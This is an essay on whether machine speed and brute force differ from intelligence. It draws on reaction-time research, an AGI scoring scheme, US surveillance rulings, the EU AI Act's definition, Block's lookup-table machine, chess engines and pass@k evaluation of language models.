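People who react faster tend to score somewhat higher on tests of general ability. *Reaction Times and Intelligence Differences* (Deary, Der and Ford, 2001) reports tests of 900 people aged about 56 in the west of Scotland. In the simplest task, they pressed a key as soon as a signal appeared. In a harder one, they pressed whichever of four keys matched the number on a screen. Reaction time had a correlation with general ability scores of −0.31 on the simple task and −0.49 on the harder one, negative because people with higher scores took less time. Squaring these correlations shows that about 10 per cent of the variation in test scores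 goes along with differences in reaction time on the simple task, and about 24 per cent on the harder one.

These are substantial correlations for tasks that take less than a second, but they leave most of the variation in scores unexplained. The intelligence test had a time limit, which may have raised the correlations. The correlations also come from comparing people with other people, whose brains all have the same basic design. A faster reaction may be a sign that a brain is working well. A machine doesn't share that design, so the correlation gives us no reason to infer that a fast machine is clever.

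*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's thinking. Its test for AGI is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities that treats speed as separate from reasoning and knowledge. Speed is one of ten broad abilities in the test, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. It is measured by ten tests worth 1 per cent each, including reading, simple sums, reaction times and moving a mouse pointer.

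A system earns the 1 per cent if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and it gets no extra credit for being faster. Time that a model spends "thinking" before it answers counts against it. A system that earned full marks for speed and none for anything else would score 10 per cent, while one that matched people at everything except speed could get about 90. Under this definition, then, a machine can fail to qualify as generally intelligent because it is slow, but speed alone is not enough to qualify. A further 6 per cent, outside the speed category, depends on how quickly and easily a system produces ideas and words from memory.

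OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored 3 out of 10 on speed, with one point each for reading, writing and arithmetic, so the whole 30-point improvement came from other abilities. Todd also notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5 was far below the human level on speed. These scores are now old for AI, and the Hendrycks and colleagues project website gives none for later models. But they count against the view, at the time, that language models were only faster than people, because GPT-5 did not reach the average adult's pace on seven of ten simple speed tests.

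Hendrycks and colleagues accept that weights other than 10 per cent could be reasonable, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. That is sensible because the value of speed depends on the job. A model that takes an hour to answer may work just as well for proving theorems but be useless for interpreting a live conversation.

### When a late answer is useless

Speed matters in weather forecasting because a forecast for tomorrow is worthless if it arrives next week. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described the first attempt to calculate the weather from the laws of physics in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). Working by hand, he took about six weeks to calculate a six-hour change in the weather over part of Europe, and the result was badly wrong. He estimated that keeping pace with the weather over the whole globe would take 64,000 people.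 In 1950, a team using the early electronic computer ENIAC needed about 24 hours to calculate a 24-hour forecast. They used simpler equations than Richardson's, so speed wasn't the only improvement. But even with a sound method, one person working by hand would have finished the forecast too late to use it.

When a task has a deadline, speed usually matters only until the deadline is met. Once a weather forecast arrives in time for people to use it, producing it ten times faster adds little by itself. But forecasters can use the time they save to make a finer map or to repeat the run from slightly different starting conditions. Like Hutter's sped-up agent, they have more time to think while the world around them changes at the same pace as before.

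The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that speed is essential to intelligence. He was replying to Searle's Chinese room, in which a man following rules would take an enormous time over each answer. In Dennett's view, a creature that cannot work out quickly enough what matters in its surroundings will fail to look after itself, and so lacks practical intelligence, however complicated its thinking may be.

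Dennett's argument is convincing for drivers, surgeons and animals in the wild, but much less so for mathematics, where a proof that took seven years is worth as much as one that took seven minutes. The argument supports including the deadline in the description of any task that has one, but it doesn't support counting speed as intelligence when there is no deadline.

Another reason to take time limits seriously, according to Griffiths, is that they may have shaped human intelligence. People who needed thousands of examples to learn to recognise a tiger would not have survived. The human brain also has a fixed capacity, so people learned to break large problems into smaller ones, each with its own goal. A machine with enough computing power can plan all the way to the final goal, so it doesn't need these intermediate goals. Experts have found some moves by Go programs alien because they couldn't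 tell what immediate goal the moves served.

On this view, some of what we admire in human thinking consists of ways to cope with being slow. A fast machine may therefore succeed without some of the cleverness that a person would need. But a machine with limited time faces the human problem too. Griffiths mentions driving and healthcare as cases in which an AI system has to decide how much computation to use on a problem before it acts. Making this decision well is an ability that we couldn't infer from the speed of the system's processor.

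### Cheap tracking and the US Constitution

Speed and low cost can also matter when no single act needs to be quick. Following a person through a city takes no rare skill, but for most of history it took so many officers that police seldom did it for long. Over the past four decades, the US Supreme Court has had to decide whether the law should change when a machine makes such work cheap. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for any action that counts as a search. An action generally counts as one when it intrudes on something a person can reasonably expect to stay private.

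In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio transmitter in a drum of chloroform that they suspected would go to a drug laboratory, then followed the car carrying it from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. They lost both the car and the signal on the way, and found the signal again with a receiver in a helicopter. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads and a police car could in principle have followed it all the way. The justices left open whether different principles might apply if the police could one day watch any citizen around the clock.

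*United States v. Jones* (2012) came closer to that situation. Police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Court decided unanimously that this was a search, but the majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three others, focused more on scale. Before computers, he wrote, the main protection of privacy was practical, because long surveillance was difficult and expensive and police rarely undertook it. If five officers had followed the car around the clock for 28 days, they would have worked 3,360 hours. At 40 dollars an hour, that would have cost more than 130,000 dollars, which few investigations would justify.

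*Knotts* depended on the first of the three meanings of "could a human do it?" in the first section, whether people could do it in principle. Alito asked whether the police would actually have done it without the machine.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of five justices adopted much of his reasoning. Investigators of a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of location records, with nearly 13,000 positions, from a suspect's phone companies. The Court called such records "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled" (extract in the National Constitution Center's *Carpenter v. United States*). It held that obtaining at least seven days of them was a search, but did not extend the ruling to older methods such as security cameras. The dissenting justices objected, among other things, that the records belonged to the phone companies and that investigators had long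 been able to demand business records.

The records cost less than following a car, and they also reached into the past. Once a robbery is over, no number of detectives with any amount of time can go back and follow a person whom nobody suspected that day. A machine that records everyone in advance therefore gives the police a record that extra officers could not produce later.

This became more important in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, police obtained location records from Google with a geofence warrant, which asks a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the central issue was whether the rule in *Carpenter* extended to a few hours of such data. The Court held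 that it did. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reports that Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, treated this as an easy extension of *Carpenter*. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the justices sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

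A police force can easily afford to follow one suspect for a few hours, so cost cannot explain this result. Following everyone near a credit union is much harder, and police cannot start doing it after the robbery.

Storing these positions does not make the phone companies' computers more intelligent than a detective. But the cases show that doing a task cheaply on a large scale can change what an institution is able to do, and how far the law needs to restrain it, even if the machine is no more skilled. That a system is only faster may therefore be no reason to leave it unregulated.

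### Software that only accelerates a calculation

Software that merely speeds up a known calculation may not count as AI under EU law. The EU's AI Act treats a program as an "AI system" only if it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on this definition in February, and the July version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), keeps the relevant wording. Under both versions, systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that serve "to accelerate and approximate traditional, well established optimisation methods", "fall outside the scope of the AI system definition".

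The Commission accepts that such systems can infer but says that they "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". One sign is that people have used a system in an established way for many years. The rule can cover programs that learn from data, such as a weather model that uses machine learning to approximate complicated processes in clouds or turbulence, so that the forecast takes less computing. Another example is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, with results similar to those of established methods. The Commission reasons that the learning in such systems improves computational performance but does not adjust how they make decisions "in an intelligent way".

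Speed and ability are hard to separate in the satellite example. The Commission notes that traditional methods may struggle to keep up with demand on the network in real time. If so, only the faster system can allocate bandwidth before demand changes, while customers still need it. Its answers may be no better than those a traditional method would reach with unlimited time.

The guidelines also place a classical chess program outside the definition if it works by searching ahead and scoring positions with fixed rules. Such a program can beat every human player, so the legal category doesn't track ability or speed. In the same document, the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a program an AI system. Deciding which passage applies to a particular program would require examining it closely.

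In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that the exclusion contradicts the Act. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that a system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. The Council reads this to mean that any one of the three is enough, and concludes that logistic regression, an old statistical method that the Commission mentions among its exclusions, falls under the Act. It also finds it bizarre to treat long use as evidence that a system does only basic data processing. This objection is strong, since a method doesn't become simpler through decades of use.

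The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission says that no list can settle the matter automatically and that each system needs its own assessment. If a system's makers say it only speeds up an older method, the assessment would have to establish whether that method could have produced the same result in time to be useful.

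## Can brute force be told apart from intelligence by what it produces?

The European Commission's guidelines classify a program by how it works, but an examiner often sees only its answers. In principle, answers alone cannot separate intelligence from brute force (trying or storing very many possibilities with little selection among them). A large enough store of prepared replies could match any behaviour of limited length. In practice, the store needed for even a short conversation would not fit in the universe, so a machine that passes a longer test must work out its replies by some compact method, though that method need not be intelligent.

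### A machine that stores every conversation

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposes a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass without thinking.

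In an hour-long test, people can type only so much, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a clever, well-funded team that lists all those in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write whatever a fictional Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

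The machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until somebody learns that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. He excludes only processing as simple as the machine's, so another machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

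One could object that the table contains the programmers' intelligence, so the example does not show intelligent behaviour without intelligence. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) therefore rules out tables that sentient beings created by acting out the replies. Block had already considered a machine that came about by cosmic accident, and judged it equally unintelligent because it still only matches text.

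Block's machine can converse for an hour, so it has a capability. His example shows that intelligence requires more than capability, and that a test score alone cannot establish that a machine is intelligent.

### How the Chinese room differs

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) uses the Chinese room to argue against the claim that a program which answers questions about a story literally understands it. In the version described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle is in a room, where he receives a script with background information, a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He follows rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back. To people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's, though he knows no Chinese.

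Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's. Searle holds that no program, however elaborate, can understand anything merely by manipulating symbols. Block objects to one very simple kind of program and believes that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. Studying a machine's program might therefore settle Block's doubt about the machine, at least in clear cases, but no discovery about the program would settle Searle's.

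A common reply to Searle is that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque objects that this depends on the book. If it contained a good course in translation, anyone who memorised it would learn Chinese. Nobody knows what a complete rulebook for Chinese conversation would contain, so Levesque turns to addition, for which we do know what a rulebook would contain.

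### A table for adding twenty numbers

Levesque imagines a person who cannot add but is asked to sum lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person has a book with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through the twentieth number, where the sum is printed. The person would always give the right answer but would not be adding.

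Each number has 10<sup>10</sup> possible values, so the book needs (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>200</sup> entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, the figure Choi (2026) uses in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, so each atom would have to store 10<sup>120</sup> entries. Levesque allows 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, and each would still have to store 10<sup>100</sup> entries. A partial table does not help. Levesque thought engineers in 2009 could build one with at most about 10<sup>20</sup> entries, and the probability that it would contain a randomly chosen list is 10<sup>−180</sup>.

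Levesque's alternative is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and rules for working through the columns and carrying. Someone who follows these rules consults the table 600 times to add the twenty numbers. He argues that anyone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of arithmetic, because the same procedure works for longer lists and longer numbers with hardly any change.

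Levesque accepts that a person can add with the help of a big table. To add twenty ten-digit numbers, for example, they could look up the sum of any two in a table of 10<sup>20</sup> entries and combine the results. He counts this as addition, with each ten-digit number treated like a single digit. But if the task were only to add two such numbers, the same table would give the answer in one step, and he would not call that adding. A test can therefore rule out a stored table of answers only if it draws on far more possible questions than any table could cover.

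### What passing a long test is evidence of

Conversation has far more possibilities than Levesque's sums. Block himself estimates that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) used this rapid growth in possibilities with conversation length to defend Turing's test as evidence of how a machine works inside.

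In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power questions a more powerful machine that it does not trust. One correct answer proves little, but a long run of them is strong statistical evidence because the machine cannot predict the questions. Suppose a machine could sustain only 90 per cent of the conversations a judge might start. It would get through 50 conversations chosen at random with probability 0.9<sup>50</sup>, about half of one per cent. A judge who sees it succeed in all 50 can therefore be fairly confident that it could handle most of the others. If no physical store could hold replies for all the possible conversations, the machine must be producing them by a more compact method.

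In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a conversation a table of stored replies could support. He assumes that speech carries 5 bits of information per word, so each extra word multiplies the storage needed by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. At 200 words a minute, a conversation of *t* seconds needs roughly 2<sup>16.7*t*</sup> bits. He then calculates how much storage spheres of various sizes could hold. His most generous assumption, which he calls a gross overestimate, is one bit in every cube whose side is a Planck length, about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres.

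| Imagined store | Bits | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One-mile radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 5.6 seconds |
| One-mile radius, one bit per Planck volume | 7 × 10<sup>115</sup> | 23.1 seconds |
| The universe, one bit per Planck volume | 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> | 36.6 seconds |

Shieber's estimate of the size of the universe hardly matters, since a radius ten times as large would add only 0.6 seconds to the limit. A store the size of the universe would also be useless, because a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. When he allows for signal travel time, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. Turing had in mind five minutes of questioning, which would take about 10<sup>1505</sup> bits. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber puts the limit at a few seconds and says that this is "no Turing Test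 at all". According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Jack Copeland thinks Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast suggest a similar reply based on limited storage.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a suitable table exists mathematically for conversations of any fixed length, so anyone who says that no program could ever pass must mean that no program of reasonable size and speed could. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a practical program must grow much more slowly. If we call the practical program intelligent and the table unintelligent, although their replies are identical, we are treating efficiency as part of intelligence. Aaronson found this idea interesting but declined to commit himself to it.

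A limit on storage excludes only one kind of brute force. The program that checks every possible set of the council's 100 proposals takes a few lines to write, so the examiner needs a deadline to exclude it. Even with both limits, the evidence covers only the kinds of question the judge might ask. If everyone knows the judge will stick to small talk, a short list of stock replies may be enough to pass.

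### What the reply from size leaves standing

Block anticipated the objection that nobody could build his machine. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and that definition fails if we can coherently describe something that meets it without being intelligent, even if the universe has too few atoms to build it. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, the whole table might fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber agrees with Block in principle and claims only that passing the test is statistical evidence of intelligence in a world with limited storage.

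Block also points out that anyone who adds a condition about size to the definition has conceded his main point, that intelligence is not only a matter of behaviour, because the condition concerns what goes on inside the machine. This seems right, but the test is still useful because behaviour can be evidence of intelligence, just as symptoms can help a doctor diagnose an infection.

It is harder to say what compactness proves. Choi tries to use it to define the difference between memorising a subject and knowing it. A system memorises if its description grows as it covers more cases, and it knows a subject if a description of fixed length covers an unlimited number. Choi's "intelligence density" is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs divided by the length of the description in bits. A table of replies to every 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10<sup>400</sup>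 entries and a density of about 10<sup>−400</sup>. For Levesque's pamphlet, the density rises without limit as the numbers get longer.

The definition separates stored answers from general methods, but it gives odd results as a definition of intelligence. By this definition, an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length does not know addition, because a circuit for longer numbers needs more parts. The pamphlet does know addition, though few people would call it intelligent. Its method is general, but only for addition. A varied conversation requires much more, so a machine that passed a test of one would have to combine many such methods or have a broader one.

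Block doubted that even this would be enough. He described a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating how every particle in their body moves, and suggested that it would be imitating thought without thinking. It would need no table of replies and could continue for a decade as easily as for an hour. This example is less convincing than the lookup table, because the simulation would reproduce all the processes that make the person intelligent. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that a similar claim, about a robot that works from a theory of a person's psychology, went too far.

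### The Lovelace test

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing, quoted by Choi, replied that machines often took him by surprise. But surprise is weak evidence of originality, since programmers are also surprised by their own mistakes.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter standard in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes if it produces something that its designers cannot explain, even with time to study it and full knowledge of the machine's design and stored data. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, so a hardware fault doesn't count. Block's machine could pass a test based on conversation alone, but it would fail this one because its programmers could point to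 the stored line.

The word "explain" is ambiguous when applied to present neural networks, however. The designers of a language model can read all its weights and repeat every calculation that led to a sentence. If that counts as an explanation, no digital program can pass the test, since a person with enough time could trace the steps of any program. If an explanation has to be one that people can understand, nobody can yet explain in detail why those billions of multiplications produced that sentence. The network then passes with a poem, but also with a dull thank-you note, or with a wrong answer to a sum if it can repeat the mistake.

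On this second reading, the test detects whether we lack an explanation of how the network works, so its result could change as researchers learned more, even if the network stayed the same. Researchers have already traced part of how language models continue a repeated pattern to components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely. A full explanation of this kind for a poem would not make the poem less original, just as we would not think less of a human poet if neuroscientists explained how she found a line.

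Mark Riedl proposed a replacement in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). A judge asks for a story, picture or other work that meets a set of conditions, and assesses the result. This goes back to judging behaviour, but the number of possible requests again makes stored answers implausible. If a judge chose ten conditions, each from a list of 1,000, there would be 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. A machine could hardly store a finished story for each, though it might still succeed by filling in a template.

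### Moving the goalposts

In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. People now call this reaction the AI effect. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that once researchers work out a piece of what we call intelligence, people dismiss it as just a computation.

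"Just a computation" is not a valid objection to a particular machine, because everything a digital computer does is computation. The phrase applies equally to a pocket calculator and to any future machine, however capable. Someone who thinks computation can never amount to intelligence has no reason to wait for test results.

But critics may also have learned something from a test. People who play chess well can usually plan and learn, so chess looked like a good sign of general ability. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it was clear that a machine could play superbly and do nothing else. The AI researcher François Chollet has since argued that skill at a task is not intelligence. Researchers learned a similar lesson in the 1960s from ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a prepared question. Block recounts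 that its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Once people knew how little the program did, they had good reason to stop treating a short, friendly chat as a test of understanding.

Critics are justified in changing a test if they can name an ability that the test was meant to indicate and that a machine lacks despite passing. They should also say in advance what result on the new test would satisfy them, and check that people can pass it. Otherwise, they could dismiss any result the machine achieves.

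By this standard, some recent proposals are easier to defend than others. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, write that chatbots exceed people in essentially all aspects of processing, including speed and memory. That is too sweeping, given how slowly GPT-5 did simple tasks in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. They say the remaining limits are the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. A critic who thinks a body is necessary can predict which tasks a system without one will fail, and others can check the prediction. Awareness is harder to defend as a requirement because researchers have no agreed way to test for it.

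### An argument about language models in 2026

The philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with colleagues in linguistics and machine learning theory, recently argued that large language models already have human-level intelligence. A 2026 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, drew 51 responses, several of which addressed the question of brute force.

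Chen, Danks and their colleagues start by defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. One commenter objected that a large enough lookup table could do any such task that involves a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This is Block's argument, and it succeeds against the definition. It gives no reason to think that language models are unintelligent, because they are too small to be such tables. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits. On Shieber's assumptions, a lookup table of that size could cover conversations of about eight words. A model may still have memorised the answer to an exam question from its training text, so examiners need questions it has not seen.

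The same commenter made a better argument, that human-like text is weaker evidence of intelligence from a language model than from a person because engineers have trained models to produce text like ours. Similarly, we can recognise fruit in a grocery shop at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. This is a good reason to ask for more varied tests and to look inside the models, but we can't infer from it what we would find.

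Others in the discussion said that language models only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between their training examples and cannot go beyond them. This is a milder form of the claim that models merely look things up. A commenter who has written a book on the subject replied that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply. Text can vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples, so by that standard models extrapolate constantly. The commenter thought it more useful to ask which procedures a network has learned, and to test the answer by altering parts of the network.

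A computer vision researcher admitted that these systems already do things he would once have assumed required human intelligence. He still suspected that language models were close to their limits, but he no longer trusted his predictions because he had been wrong before.

Another commenter wanted to compare the machine with a human who uses the same energy and space. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, we are firing a projectile from a huge cannon along a bird's flight path and announcing that we have achieved flight. The analogy suggests checking how much of the machine's performance would remain if it had less energy and space. It doesn't show that the machine failed at the task, since the cannonball does cover the distance.

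## What happens when the machine gets less computation or the human more time?

One way to test whether a machine is more capable or only faster is to give it less computation, or give people more time, and see who is ahead. If the machine leads after an hour but trails after a week, its lead came largely from speed. If it still leads after a large cut in computation, speed can't be the whole explanation. Chess players and programmers have varied computation and time in this way for decades, and researchers now do the same with language models.

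### Fewer positions, better chess

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in their 1997 match. Its special chips examined up to 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in three minutes, while Kasparov could consider perhaps a few a second, so it was reasonable to say that he had lost to speed.

Programmers already knew how much the strength of such machines depended on computation. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent against them. Around 1980, Ken Thompson had his program Belle play against copies of itself that looked fewer moves ahead. Each extra half-move of depth added roughly 200 points but meant searching several times as many positions.

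Later engines needed to examine far fewer positions than Deep Blue. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's peak. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, beat the engine Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. But it ran a large neural network on every position, so it did not necessarily do less computation.

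A test can also remove the search entirely. AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, have one network output that proposes moves and another that scores positions, and either can choose a move without looking further ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues entered these search-free versions in a tournament against the full programs, which they limited to 400 search steps per move (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024).

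| Program | Proposes a move, no search | Scores each legal move, no search | With 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With search, Leela was rated 440 points higher than even the better of its searchless versions, a gap that gives it an expected score of about 93 per cent against that version. But Leela was still strong without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a program using only Leela's move proposals reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best humans.

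Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network on positions from ten million human games, labeled with Stockfish's estimate of how good each legal move was. The network plays without search and reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz games on Lichess, where each player has only a few minutes. It can't be looking up most of its moves, because almost every new game soon reaches positions not in the training data.

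Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think that claim goes beyond the evidence. The same network rated only 2299 against other engines, and online ratings run well above those from over-the-board games. Nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours. So we know how well the networks play with little computation, but not whether people would catch up with more time.

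Newer networks need even less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is rated 2374 without search and uses 7.6 billion operations per move. The network by Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2299 on the same scale and uses 427 billion. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for the brain is about right, a human brain does 7.6 billion operations in eight millionths of a second. The newer network's strength therefore doesn't come from a large amount of computation during play.

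Much of the computation has moved into training. Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days on a single processor, about 24 years, to label the positions that Ruoss and colleagues used. "Without search" means only that no separate program tries out moves. A network may still look ahead internally, and Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela's network has learned to do this. Cutting computation during play therefore tests whether a system still needs to search then, but it doesn't remove what the system learned from earlier searches.

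The strongest engines combine a good network with search. When Monroe and colleagues put their network into Leela, the engine gained more than 100 points over the older network at each of three time limits. With the new network, Leela beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

### Chess with days for every move

Correspondence chess players commonly have several days for each move, and the international federation's rules allow them to consult engines. The format therefore gives humans better tools as well as more time, so it doesn't test the effect of time alone.

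In 2005 the chess engine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best grandmasters, by 5½ to ½ at ordinary tournament speed. But it lost both games of a correspondence match to Arno Nickel, who had days for each move and engines to help him. Nickel's wins show that a person with time and engines could find moves that Hydra missed, perhaps by choosing which lines the engines should examine more deeply. Because he used engines, they don't show that a person could beat Hydra with extra time alone.

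More time probably helped people more than machines in the early decades of computer chess. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon distinguished programs that examine every move to a fixed depth from programs that examine only promising ones. Human experts are good at choosing promising moves and can follow a few lines very far, so slower games gave them more chance to use that skill. This advantage shrank as engines became more selective.

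Today it is hard to tell what the human contributes. The great majority of games in top correspondence events end in draws, and someone who copied a strong engine's first choice on every move would presumably draw most games too. If the human's contribution rarely changes the result, it will barely affect the ratings.

A machine's time needs a limit just as a human's does. Shannon estimated that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games of chess. A program that searched them all would play perfectly, so if time didn't matter, machines would have become superhuman at chess as soon as somebody described such a program. Giving the machine unlimited time is the same mistake as giving the clerk thousands of years to write one word.

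### A hundred attempts at one problem

With language models, researchers can change the budget by allowing more attempts. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on the second attempt after failing on the first. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

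pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 40 per cent in ten attempts (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) and more than 99 per cent in a hundred.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

This calculation applies to a single problem. A model that averages 5 per cent on a test may have a 5 per cent chance on every problem, or it may always solve one problem in twenty and never the rest. With a hundred attempts at each problem, the first model would solve nearly everything and the second would still solve 5 per cent. Researchers therefore measure pass@k separately for each problem. They draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* of those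 answers would include a correct one.

Repeated attempts are useful only if somebody can recognise the correct answer. A programmer can run a hundred versions of a program through the same tests and keep one that passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of real software faults one model repaired rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. A client who receives a hundred legal opinions, five of them correct, but who can't tell which are correct, is hardly better off than with one. Choosing the most common opinion won't help if thirty of the wrong ones agree.

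Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that researchers often use to test AI, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once. A high score after that many attempts means little unless somebody also checks the reasoning.

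### Does training add ability or make success more likely?

Many recent language models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training starts from a base model, often one that has only learned to predict text. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The trained model scores higher than the base model when each gets one attempt per problem. It may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only succeed more often on problems the base model could already solve.

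*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both the same number of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

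Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A on 5 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. Training raises its success rate on A to 90 per cent, but the model stops solving B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only A.

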